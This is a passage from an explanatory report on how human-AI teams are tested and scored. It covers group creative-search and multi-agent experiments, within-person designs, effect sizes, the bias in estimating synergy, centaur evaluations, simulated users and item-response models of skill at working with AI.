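Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest experiments on mixed groups, reported in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "satellite", and after each guess saw a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word. An exact match scored about 202. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and the best guess so far passed to the next round as a hint.

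In the human-only groups, a different person played each round. In the AI-only groups, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round, and in the mixed groups, chance decided whether a person or the model played next. The experimenters didn't tell people that some guesses might come from an AI. They ran 200 games for each type of group and averaged the best score from every round:

| Group | Average best score |
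|---|---|
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 | 72.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 65.25 |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.08 |

The mixed groups also scored significantly higher than the human-only groups over the whole game. But the human-only groups caught up in the last two rounds, so the advantage of adding AI was mainly speed. An experiment that scored only the final answer would have shown a much smaller advantage.

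The model kept guessing words close to the hint even when the hint was bad. Li and colleagues classified 99% of the AI-only rounds as this kind of local search, whereas people tried more distant words when the hint had a low score. The model did much better in mixed groups than among copies of itself, while people's scores hardly changed. Most of the mixed groups' advantage therefore came from better guesses by the model, which had more promising words to start from.

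Some of the gain came from having different kinds of players. Combining the two AI models raised the score by about 7.6 points over Gemini alone, about a third of the 22.5-point gain from combining Gemini with people. Changing the prompt, passing on more information or making the model's output more random did not help. However, both models are at least a year old, and a newer one might search more widely by itself.

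This is good evidence of synergy on one task, but it can't establish a c factor, which requires correlating the same groups' scores across different kinds of tasks. The ten target words were all items in the same game, and no group stayed together for a second kind of task. The groups were also chains of strangers who never talked to each other.

### Teams made only of AI models

Teams without people provide a useful comparison, because they show whether putting capable members together is enough. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four language models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The abstract reports that they fell short of their "expert" by up to 41.1% on standard benchmarks. That figure is easy to misread, because the expert was whichever model did best on each particular question. The standard was therefore the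 score of an ideal team that always picked a correct answer if any member had one. The results look different beside the best single model:

| Benchmark | Team | Best single model | Ideal team | Synergy | Shortfall from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% | −0.5 | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% | −2.0 | 14.4% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% | −1.0 | 18.1% |
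| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% | −1.0 | 41.1% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% | −10.5 | 20.3% |

Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the team and the best single model were practically level on all five benchmarks except mathematics. Teams did better when the experimenters told them which member was strongest on each question, information nobody would have in real use. With that help, they beat the best single model by 5 to 8 points on three benchmarks.

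In separate survival-ranking tasks, Pappu and colleagues gave one model the expert's information and told the others who had it. The teams still made far more errors than the expert alone, and larger teams did worse. The transcripts show that teams often compromised between the expert's ranking and the other members' guesses. Compromising also protected teams from a member instructed to sabotage the ranking. These tasks used small, older models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini), so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

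None of this measures a general factor either, because the teams' members changed from one benchmark to the next, so scores on different benchmarks don't belong to the same team. *Superminds Test* (2026) applies the idea of structured group tasks, taken from research on human groups, to societies of AI agents, but a factor found there might not appear in teams that include people.

### What an AI does to the conversation

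Another approach is to predict a team's results from measures of how it communicates. In human groups, members' skill at reading other people partly predicts *c*. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) argues that a mixed group needs two versions of this skill, since people have to understand what information the machine has and the machine has to infer what the people know.

*Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) describes an early attempt to build the AI side of a human-AI team. Westby and Riedl used an experiment in which 145 people in 29 teams of five solved a fictional art theft. Each person had one clue that everyone shared and one private clue, and could message only some teammates. Westby and Riedl then created a software agent for each person. It read the messages that person had sent and received, and used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for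 updating a probability on new evidence, to estimate what each teammate believed about the culprit.

People named the right culprit 66.2% of the time, and the agents did so 77.2% of the time. The agents' accuracy rose to 82.1% when each agent could also forward one message to each neighbor, chosen to bring their beliefs closer together. Accuracy was 79.0% when the forwarded message was random, so choosing the message this way added about 3 points.

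The agents replayed old conversations, so no person worked with one, despite the paper's title. The 82.1% is the accuracy of the agents' own answers, and real people might have ignored the forwarded messages. Westby and Riedl also chose the agents' settings to maximize accuracy on the same data, which inflates the 77.2%. With settings chosen to fit people's actual decisions, the agents scored 72.8%.

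The method may be more useful for measuring teams than as a teammate. A score for how informative people's messages were in the first quarter of the conversation explained about 8% of the variation in team performance. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test explains up to 3%, but that figure comes from much larger samples and other tasks. The 8% figure comes from 29 teams, which are too few to estimate it with any precision.

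An AI teammate may change the conversation it joins. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 33 small groups of students had 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to rescue a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI with the persona of a fellow student. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the AI talked the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' messages.

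Students who worked with the AI also took up other members' ideas less. Their average responsiveness score was 0.065, compared with 0.098 in the all-human groups, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27). The more the AI dominated a conversation, the less valued the students felt (*r* = −.52). With 16 groups, that correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −.8.

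The comparison is seriously flawed because the groups with AI had one fewer person, as the researchers acknowledge. Two people may interact differently from three whether or not an AI is present, so adding groups of just two students would have helped separate the effect of the AI from that of group size. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the experiment tested only one talkative persona, on a small model, and had no strong measure of decision quality. The AI may therefore have harmed the students' interactions without making their decisions worse. This model is not the only one to dominate a group, since Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, had already found that a GPT-4 teammate often led the group's thinking.

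Measures from human groups, such as how evenly members share the talking, may not carry over to tests of *c* in teams that include AI. If an AI talks the most in every team, uneven turn-taking may reflect the AI's settings more than how well the team works.

### Abilities of the AI and abilities of the team

Several recent papers propose ways to build mixed teams but do not yet test whether those teams have a general ability. A framework from Carnegie Mellon University distributes reasoning, memory and attention across people and AI systems. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* suggests having an AI track who in the team knows what.

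A theoretical framework published in October 2026 provides a useful check on such proposals. It covers organizational teams that stay together over many rounds of work and defines collective intelligence much as the c-factor research does, but researchers using it must first specify the range of tasks. Its central rule is that a property built into the AI does not by itself show that the team has a corresponding property. For example, an AI may store every document a team has written, but the team has a better memory only if people consult the AI at the right moments and get what they need. Researchers would have to observe the team at work, rather than inspect the software, to show that this happens.

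The framework also distinguishes a team's setup, how its members work together, and its general ability. These are easy to confuse when the same vendor supplies the AI and reports the results. The first step is to check the setup and the measurements, and following teams over time comes later. The framework is still a research plan and has not produced any scores.

The rule also matters for the statistics, because an AI might improve some of the separate memory, attention and reasoning abilities that Kommol and colleagues found in human groups more than others. If it gave every team an equally good memory, teams would no longer differ in memory, and the general factor could reflect only the remaining differences. Researchers would therefore need to test the factor structure again in human-AI teams, since a set of tests that yields one factor in human teams might yield several, or none, when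 an AI joins.

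## How is a human-AI team tested and scored?

A test of a human-AI team is an experiment whose designers have to decide who takes part, what they work on, which tools and how much time they get, and who works with the AI. These choices can affect the result more than the scoring formula does.

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave programming problems to 45 people, who solved some alone and some with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The researchers also tested Copilot alone.

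### People, tasks and budgets

The participants were computing students and recent graduates who already used coding assistants regularly. Choosing experienced users kept the time it takes to learn the software from affecting the results, but the results may not apply to beginners or professional programmers. People also differ in how well they work with AI. Item response theory, a family of statistical models explained later, can separate this skill from how well they work alone.

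Experimenters also decide how much participants can learn during a test. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In most of the experiments, participants were never told whether their answers were right. Synergy was somewhat higher in the experiments that gave this feedback, though they may have differed in other ways too. At work, people often find out eventually whether the AI was right, so a test without feedback may underestimate an established team.

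Luo and colleagues chose programming problems that AI could rarely solve. They wrote 45 problem templates and kept a template only if a standard model solved at most 5% of 20 versions of it and each of several leading models solved at most 10% of 10 versions. The problems were difficult because they involved vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. They also included tedious work that would slow down a person without AI. This selection guaranteed that AI alone would score low. Since people were almost certain to be the stronger partner, the team would show synergy if Copilot helped people at all. The results apply only to problems that were slightly too hard for AI in mid-2025.

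Everyone worked in the same online code editor, with a limit of 60 minutes per problem. There was no fixed computing budget. The teams used an average of 2.2 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 0.5 million for Copilot alone. The extra computing could explain part of the teams' advantage, but not a large part, because Copilot solved only about 3% of the problems even with ten attempts at each.

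| Condition | Problems solved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% |
| Copilot alone, with a researcher fixing procedural failures | 2.89% | 1.70–4.88% |
| People alone | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% |
| People with Copilot | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% |

Augmentation was 31.11 − 18.89 = 12.2 percentage points, and synergy was the same because people did better alone than Copilot did.

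The table has two AI-alone scores because "alone" is hard to define. *Cyborg evals*, an essay that proposes regular tests of human-AI teams, points out that somebody always has to write the AI's instructions and build the software around it. The difference between the two scores was small here, but it could determine whether a team shows synergy if the team's score were closer to them.

A poor choice of conditions can also bias a test toward showing a gain. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave three AI agents 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. When an agent failed a job, it could try again with written feedback from a human expert. One round of feedback raised the completion rate of the best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, from 39.8% to 51.2%. But the agents retried only jobs they had failed, so the rate could not fall. They might have completed some of those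 jobs on another attempt without feedback. The experiment had no condition to check this, so it can't show how much of the gain of about 11 points came from the feedback and how much came from the extra attempt.

### Same people or different people?

In a between-person experiment, the experimenter randomly assigns each participant to work either with the AI or without it. In a within-person experiment, each participant works both ways, on different tasks, and the experimenter compares their two scores.

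Within-person experiments need far fewer people because differences in ability largely cancel out. Suppose the scores in both conditions have a standard deviation of σ, and each person's two scores correlate at *r*. With *N* people in total, the estimated difference between the conditions has a variance of:

- 4σ²/*N* in a between-person experiment, with half the people in each condition
- 2σ²(1 − *r*)/*N* in a within-person experiment

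If *r* is .6, the within-person variance is a fifth as large, so the experiment needs a fifth as many people for the same precision.

Comparing each person's results with and without AI can greatly lower the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect. In CentaurEval, Luo and colleagues had each person attempt two problems alone and two with Copilot, for 90 attempts in each condition. If those attempts had all come from different people, a standard test would have given a p-value of about .06. The study instead compared each person's own results and got .007. Its figures are consistent with 13 people solving one more problem with Copilot, 2 solving one fewer, and 30 solving the same number both ways.

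The drawback is that one condition can affect the other. Someone who learns a technique from the AI may use it later when working alone, which raises the human-alone score and makes augmentation look smaller. Luo and colleagues varied the order of the tasks, used every problem equally often in both conditions and held two sessions 24 hours apart. Varying the order balances out ordinary practice and tiredness, but not an effect that carries over mainly from one condition to the other. Measuring whether using AI improves or erodes people's unaided skill requires different people in each condition, because people keep what they learned with the AI.

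In between-person experiments, people in the no-AI group may use AI anyway, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of AI's effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring what participants use. Where colleagues or classmates are likely to share an AI, it recommends assigning whole offices or classes, rather than individuals, to each condition. This reduces unintended AI use but requires more participants, because people in the same office or class tend to have similar results.

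### Hedges' *g*

One experiment counts correct diagnoses, another rates essays and another times programmers. Researchers who want to compare the results need a common scale, and most use Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. For augmentation, the formula is:

- *g* = *J* × (*M*ₜ − *M*ₕ) / *s*
- *s* = √{[(*n*ₜ − 1)*s*ₜ² + (*n*ₕ − 1)*s*ₕ²] / (*n*ₜ + *n*ₕ − 2)}
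- *J* = 1 − 3 / [4(*n*ₜ + *n*ₕ) − 9]

Here *M* is the average score, *n* is the number of people, and *s*ₜ and *s*ₕ are the standard deviations for people with AI (t) and people alone (h). The pooled standard deviation *s* combines the two, and *J* corrects the result because small samples tend to exaggerate it.

As an invented example, suppose 20 people with AI average 70 points with a standard deviation of 12, and 20 people without it average 62 points with a standard deviation of 16:

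- *s* = √[(19 × 144 + 19 × 256) / 38] = √200 = 14.1
- the uncorrected difference is (70 − 62) / 14.1 = 0.57
- *J* = 1 − 3/151 = 0.98
- *g* = 0.98 × 0.57 = 0.55

If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with the AI would do better than roughly 70% of people without it. But with only 40 people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 1.19 standard deviations, so this experiment could not rule out that the AI made no difference.

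For synergy, the better partner's score replaces *M*ₕ. Vaccaro and colleagues also reverse the sign for measures where lower is better, such as completion time, so a positive *g* always means the team did better.

A large *g* can come with a small practical benefit. The 8-point gain above would give a *g* of about 1 among people with very similar abilities (a standard deviation of 8) and about 0.4 in a more mixed group (a standard deviation of 20). Someone deciding whether to buy the AI should therefore also look at the gain in points, minutes or errors.

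### Why synergy is harder to show than augmentation

Synergy is the smaller of the team's leads over the person and over the AI, so it can never be larger than augmentation.

Measurement error makes synergy even harder to demonstrate. Experimenters estimate each partner's ability from a limited number of tasks and use the higher estimate as the baseline. When the partners are equally good, the higher estimate usually belongs to whichever was luckier, so the baseline is too high on average.

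If both partners have the same true score μ, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of *e*, the average baseline is μ + *e*/√π, or about μ + 0.56*e*. For example, if a person and an AI each have a true score of 70% and the standard error is 4 points, the baseline averages 72.3%. A team with a true score of 72% then has a true synergy of +2 points, but its measured synergy would average −0.3 points.

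The bias matters most for evenly matched partners and nearly disappears when one is clearly better. If the AI's true score were 80% and the person's 70%, the same errors would raise the baseline by less than 0.1 points, because the person's measured score would rarely exceed the AI's. The bias therefore can't explain a shortfall like the one in the hotel-review experiment, where the AI led by 18 points. It is also smaller when both partners answer the same questions, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

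In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experimenters estimated accuracy from 500 images and others from as few as 15 items. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 2 percentage points with 500 questions and 12 with 15. Recruiting more people does not reduce this error if they all answer the same 15 questions. The meta-analysis did not correct for this problem, because it weighted experiments by the variation among participants.

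One remedy is to use half the tasks to decide which partner is better and the other half to measure that partner's score. Another is to compare the team with each partner separately and report synergy only if the team beats both. The second test is strict. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the team's lead over each partner, its chance of detecting both leads is between 64% and 80%.

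### The value of a human minute

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* that researchers should make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. (Chess players call a human-computer team a centaur.) They worry that tests of AI alone encourage developers to build systems that replace people instead of helping them.

A project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, explains the method. An evaluation has to specify the human participants, the interface and the scoring rule. It can also include transcripts, which help researchers see where a collaboration went wrong. The score comes from a production function, which economists use to relate a firm's output to its capital and labor:

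*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

The team's performance is *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the computing budget, *L* is the number of minutes of human time, and each model has its own function *f*. The human-alone score is *f*(0, *L*), and the AI-alone score is *f*(*K*, 0). The marginal value of human time, ∂*f*/∂*L*, is the change in the score from one more minute.

In these invented scores, the computing budget for the team stays the same throughout:

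| Human minutes | Human-alone score | Team score | Change in team score per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | – |
| 10 | 25 | 72 | +1.2 |
| 20 | 40 | 78 | +0.6 |
| 30 | 50 | 77 | −0.1 |
| 40 | 56 | 73 | −0.4 |

The AI scores 60 alone. After 20 minutes of human work the team reaches 78, so synergy is 78 − 60 = 18 points. More time then lowers the score, possibly because the person has corrected the obvious mistakes and started to change answers that were already right. At 40 minutes, synergy is still 73 − 60 = 13 points and augmentation is 73 − 56 = 17. Testing only the 40-minute limit would therefore show a successful team, but not that the team scores higher at 20 minutes.

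If 40 minutes is only a limit, people can stop early, so a decline means that they don't notice when they are making things worse. If the experimenter makes everyone use the full time, the decline may result from that rule. The experimenter also has to assign time limits at random, because people who choose their own tend to spend longer on tasks they find difficult, which can make extra time look harmful even when it helps.

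A positive marginal value may still not justify the cost. Yi and colleagues calculate a break-even point by dividing the extra cost of human help by the increase in the success rate. If expert feedback cost $10 per job and raised the success rate by 11.5 points, it would be worth buying for jobs worth more than 10 / 0.115, or about $87. (The $10 is an invented price.)

The production function is much more informative than three scores, but estimating it takes a lot of data. Testing every combination of four time limits, three computing budgets and two models requires 24 conditions. The Stanford page suggests recruiting crowd workers, comparing models inside products that people already use, or holding competitions for human-AI teams.

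### A proposal for routine team tests

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, share the concern that benchmarks steer developers toward replacing people. They add that benchmarks neglect abilities a good partner needs, such as asking useful questions and admitting uncertainty. They would keep benchmarks but make them the cheapest of three tiers:

1. Benchmarks of the model alone, for quick screening
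2. Tests with stand-ins for real users, for improving a design
3. Tests with real people, mainly for systems close to deployment

Kulveit and colleagues also propose 13 metrics in three groups:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Team performance | Quality of results, efficiency, robustness, innovation |
| Effects on the person | Satisfaction, skill, mental effort, appropriate reliance on the AI, sense of control |
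| Quality of the collaboration | Efficient communication, shared understanding, adaptability, recovery from errors |

The weight of each metric would depend on the work. For a person who supervises an AI's decisions, Kulveit and colleagues would prioritize how many errors the person catches and how long they stay attentive. That flexibility is sensible, but it would let a developer publish only the metrics on which its model does well. Choosing the metrics before the test would prevent this.

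As a first trial, they suggest giving people real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from open-source software projects. There would be four conditions:

- a person alone
- the AI alone
- a person and the AI working at the same time
- a person and the AI working at different times, for example with the AI drafting and the person revising later

The experimenters would count resolved issues, check the quality of the code and record the time taken. They would also record how often people accepted or overrode the AI's suggestions, and whether they were right to. Participants would solve other problems without AI before and after the session, to show whether their own skill had changed.

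This design would measure both augmentation and synergy. But a model may have seen the solutions to public issues in its training data, which would inflate its score when it works alone. Using only issues that developers resolved after the model's training data ends would avoid this. The proposal also doesn't say how many people the trial would need.

### Cost and variability

A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, estimates that testing a new model with software engineers would cost about $10,000 for 50 tasks of about an hour each, or roughly $200 an hour.

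That budget would give only a rough answer if each task were scored as pass or fail. With 50 attempts per model and about half of them successful, the difference between two models would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 800 attempts per model, or $160,000 at the same rate. A leading AI developer could easily afford this for a major release, but most university researchers could not. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing test platforms and saving the expensive tests for promising systems. Timing the tasks, as the post proposes, could also provide more information per attempt.

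People also vary in skill, motivation and strategy, which makes results noisy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that within-person designs and large enough samples can deal with much of this. They also think the variation is worth testing, because a good AI partner should adapt to different users. This answers the objection for a single experiment, but comparing models across experiments is harder, since a higher team score might only mean that one laboratory recruited better participants. To make such comparisons, every laboratory would need to measure its participants' skill in the same way, including their skill at working with AI.

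Repeating a team test is difficult too. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such experiments. They described difficulties such as models that change quickly, uneven skill at using AI, and participants whose normal use of AI keeps shifting. Paskov and colleagues report that some experimenters are responding by using standard sets of tasks and keeping fixed versions of the test software.

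*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard of evidence for new claims about AI, a p-value below .005, because when researchers repeat social-science experiments, the effects are typically less than half as large as the original ones. CentaurEval's p-value of .007 narrowly misses that threshold. The paper also recommends stating a result together with its limits. For CentaurEval, a report could say that access to Copilot raised the success rate by 12 points on hour-long problems that AI could not solve alone, among 45 computing students and recent graduates who regularly used coding assistants.

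### Simulated users

A cheaper option is to have a language model play the user. Kulveit and colleagues support this for early testing but warn that simulated users probably lack many of real people's biases, emotions and signs of tiredness.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulated users differ from real ones in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, normally played by a language model. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared these people with 31 simulators, keeping the agent the same.

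Each simulator received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembled real users. The score is the average of six measures. Four cover how the users behaved in conversation, and the other two cover how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The simulators were too easy to work with. They gave all the relevant information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and tried something else when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have complained. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulators also rated the agent too generously. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users, but the models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, are now about a year old or older.

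Errors like these could change which assistant looks best. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, many conversations failed because people left out important symptoms. An assistant that never asks about missing symptoms could do well with a simulated patient who mentions everything, and then fail with real patients. Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, so the same errors could affect how the assistants behave. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's ability to work with real people. Training the simulator on real conversations may help, as in the ChatBench work covered in a later section.

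The results support limiting simulators to early screening, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. Even then, researchers should check that a simulator ranks assistants in the same order as real users do.

### If people have little left to add

Stronger models may make some team tests pointless. *Cyborg evals* uses chess as an example. By 2005, computers were better than the best human players, but a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Whether people still helped between 2010 and 2017 is disputed, and since then adding a person has given no advantage. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the same could happen to their programming problems.

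Unlike a benchmark, a team test can show when people no longer improve on the AI's results. *Cyborg evals* proposes tracking the "cyborg gap", the team score minus the AI-alone score, with each new model. (When the AI is the stronger partner, this equals synergy.) A gap of zero would show that people no longer help on those tasks. The tasks have to remain difficult, though, because the gap also disappears when the AI alone gets a perfect score.

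This weakens part of the case for team tests. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, like Kulveit and colleagues, hope that measuring collaboration will encourage developers to build AI that depends on people. But if the measurements show that people make the results worse, employers would have a reason to remove people from the work.

The human-alone score is also becoming harder to measure. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI capabilities, found that more developers were declining to join its latest productivity experiment because they did not want to work without AI. Of the surveyed developers, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the experiment for the same reason. METR therefore believes its estimate of how much AI speeds people up is probably too low.

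*Cyborg evals* describes a bias in the opposite direction. Programmers who have come to depend on AI may be slower without it than they used to be, which would make the AI's benefit look larger. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

*Cyborg evals* suggests comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the experimenter could keep adding new tasks. This comparison shows how much better one model is than another as a partner, but it can't measure augmentation.

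### Are developers using team tests?

Researchers have run many separate experiments on human-AI teams, but regular team testing of new models is still mostly a proposal. Yi and colleagues plan to keep adding new jobs to UpBench, but it tests agents that receive human feedback, not people using AI in their own work. According to the Stanford project page, the lab's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation, and Kulveit and colleagues present their four-condition trial as a suggestion for others. *Cyborg evals* lists existing tests that would suit human-AI teams, from forecasting to running a simulated business, and notes that no team scores had been published for any of them.

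Kulveit and colleagues urge developers to publish team results when they release a model, which suggests that this was not standard practice in 2026. The closest equivalent is research on dangerous capabilities, which tests, for example, whether access to a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Kulveit and colleagues regard these tests as evaluations of a human-AI team. Those that compare people with and without the model measure a form of augmentation, although here a low score is the good result.

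Developers and researchers often call this benefit "uplift". According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI rarely uses the word and has applied it to improvements between versions of a model. An uplift figure in a release document therefore may not come from an experiment with people.

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2026 edition that classified 52% of tasks as helping people with their work, up from 47% in 2025. This figure is not a team score, because it doesn't compare people's results with Claude to what they or the model would have achieved alone.

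## Is skill at working with AI separate from skill at working alone?

A person who scores well on a test taken with an AI model may know the subject, be good at using the model, or have been given easy questions. A team score combines these factors, but item response theory, which psychologists use to design and score exams, can estimate them separately. It is the basis of the main attempt so far to find out whether working with AI is a separate skill.

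### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest of these models gives each person one number for ability (θ) and each question one number for difficulty (*b*). Both numbers are on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

This formula is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a person has an ability of 1. On a question with difficulty 0, ability minus difficulty is 1, so the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 73%. On a question with difficulty 2, the difference is −1 and the chance is 27%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

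The curve flattens at both ends, so one extra point of ability raises a 50% chance to 73% but a 95% chance only to 98%.

Researchers can't observe θ or *b* directly, so they estimate both together by finding values that fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. Someone who gets ten hard questions right therefore receives a higher ability estimate than someone who gets ten easy ones right, which lets researchers compare people who answered different questions.

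Researchers often add a number *a*, called discrimination, for how sharply a question separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it. The curve then depends on *a*(θ − *b*). *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses this version to estimate AI models' knowledge and reasoning as two separate abilities.

A single θ is enough only if all the answers depend on one ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that checking a proof may require a different ability from writing one. Answering a question with an AI may likewise require a different ability from answering it alone.

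### Two abilities for each person

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, give each person one ability for solo work (θ) and another for work with AI (κ). Their model also accounts for the strength of the AI and the difficulty of the question. In a simplified version, these are the quantities that go into the logistic curve:

- alone: θ − *b*
- with AI: κ + *m* − *b*

Here *m* is the AI model's own contribution. The full model estimates these quantities with Bayes' rule and also includes moment-to-moment changes in how a person works with the AI.

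Here are two invented people and a question with a difficulty of 1, with *m* also set to 1:

| | Solo ability (θ) | Ability with AI (κ) | Chance alone | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 62% |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 27% | 73% |

Ana does better than Ben when each works alone, but worse when each works with the AI. If people's skill with AI (κ) always rose and fell with their skill alone (θ), this reversal could not happen, and one ability per person would be enough.

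Riedl and Weidmann applied the model to data from 667 people, who answered some benchmark questions alone and others with access to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The questions covered subjects such as math, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got about 56% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%, according to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*.

Access to GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains "synergy", but in this report's terms they are augmentation, because they are measured against people working alone. The Llama result is more surprising because people gained a lot from a model that did considerably worse than they did.

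*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) gives more of the statistical results. To test whether the two abilities differ, the researchers used the expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts answers it has not seen. Treating the abilities as distinct improved this measure by 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2. That is an improvement of about five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

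But the two abilities could be distinct and still closely related. The measure adds up small improvements over thousands of answers, so with enough data it would clearly distinguish even two abilities that correlate at .9. They probably are related, since the people who did best alone also tended to do best with AI. "High-skilled people remain high-skilled with AI," Riedl told Northeastern University. The distinction therefore doesn't imply that an employer's best people will be poor at using AI.

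### Who gained most

People with lower solo ability gained the most from AI, though not enough to catch up with those of higher ability. AI also helped more on harder questions, and Riedl and Weidmann describe it as a "cognitive amplifier" for difficult tasks.

The shape of the logistic curve could explain much of this. Suppose that the AI gives everyone exactly the same advantage, 1.5 points on the ability scale. That is about enough to raise the average person from 56% to 85%, which matches the gain with GPT-4o. People who start from different levels then gain very different amounts:

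| Chance alone | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | +33 |
| 56% | 85% | +29 |
| 80% | 95% | +15 |
| 95% | 99% | +4 |

The person who starts at 95% gains least because they have almost no room to improve. Gains on easy questions are small for the same reason. Weaker users do gain more, which matters if the goal is more right answers, but this can happen even if the AI isn't especially well suited to weaker users or harder questions.

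Riedl and Rosas report evidence for this simpler explanation. Letting the effect of a question's difficulty differ from user to user did not improve predictions. The test had an 80% chance of detecting such differences even if they were only 16% as large as the main effect.

The same pattern appears in the individual answers. People went from a wrong answer alone to a right answer with AI on 17–19% of the easiest questions and 31–38% of the hardest. If people already get 80% of the easy questions right alone, at most 20% of their answers can go from wrong to right. The rate on the hardest questions is too high to come from guessing, since someone who guessed at random among four options both times would go from wrong to right only 19% of the time.

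### More than copying?

People did better with AI even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, where copying its answers would not help. This is the strongest evidence that a high κ reflects more than copying a good model's answers. The estimated gain on these questions was 0.80 on the logistic scale (interval 0.59 to 1.01), which would raise a 30% chance of a right answer to 49%.

People who gained more on these questions also tended to gain more on questions that the AI could solve. The correlation between the two gains was .80, with a wide interval of .53 to .96. (This is not the correlation between solo ability and ability with AI.) A tendency to copy the AI should not, by itself, have produced this correlation.

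Riedl and Rosas use these results to argue for synergy in another sense, which comes from information theory. They divide what a person (*H*) and an AI (*A*) reveal about an outcome (*Y*) into four parts:

*I*(*H*, *A*; *Y*) = unique to *H* + unique to *A* + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, if two people each flip a coin in private, neither knows whether the coins match until they compare them.

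The argument is a process of elimination. On questions that the AI can't solve, it provides almost no information by itself, so the part unique to *A* is close to zero. The redundant part can't exceed the information from the weaker source, so it is close to zero too. If the question is also too hard for the person alone, little remains except the synergistic part. Since people still improved, Riedl and Rosas conclude that some of the information was synergistic.

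This standard is much easier to meet than beating the better partner. A team could gain on questions the AI gets wrong, lose more on questions the AI gets right, and score below the AI overall while still having synergistic information.

Riedl and Rosas's definition of synergy also includes cases where the AI merely prompts people to remember something they already knew. By that reasoning, a timer that made people think for another minute would create synergy too. Giving some people a second attempt without AI would show how much of the gain comes from the extra thought. "Could not solve alone" is also a loose category, because a model that fails a question once may get it right when someone rewords it.

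### Perspective-taking

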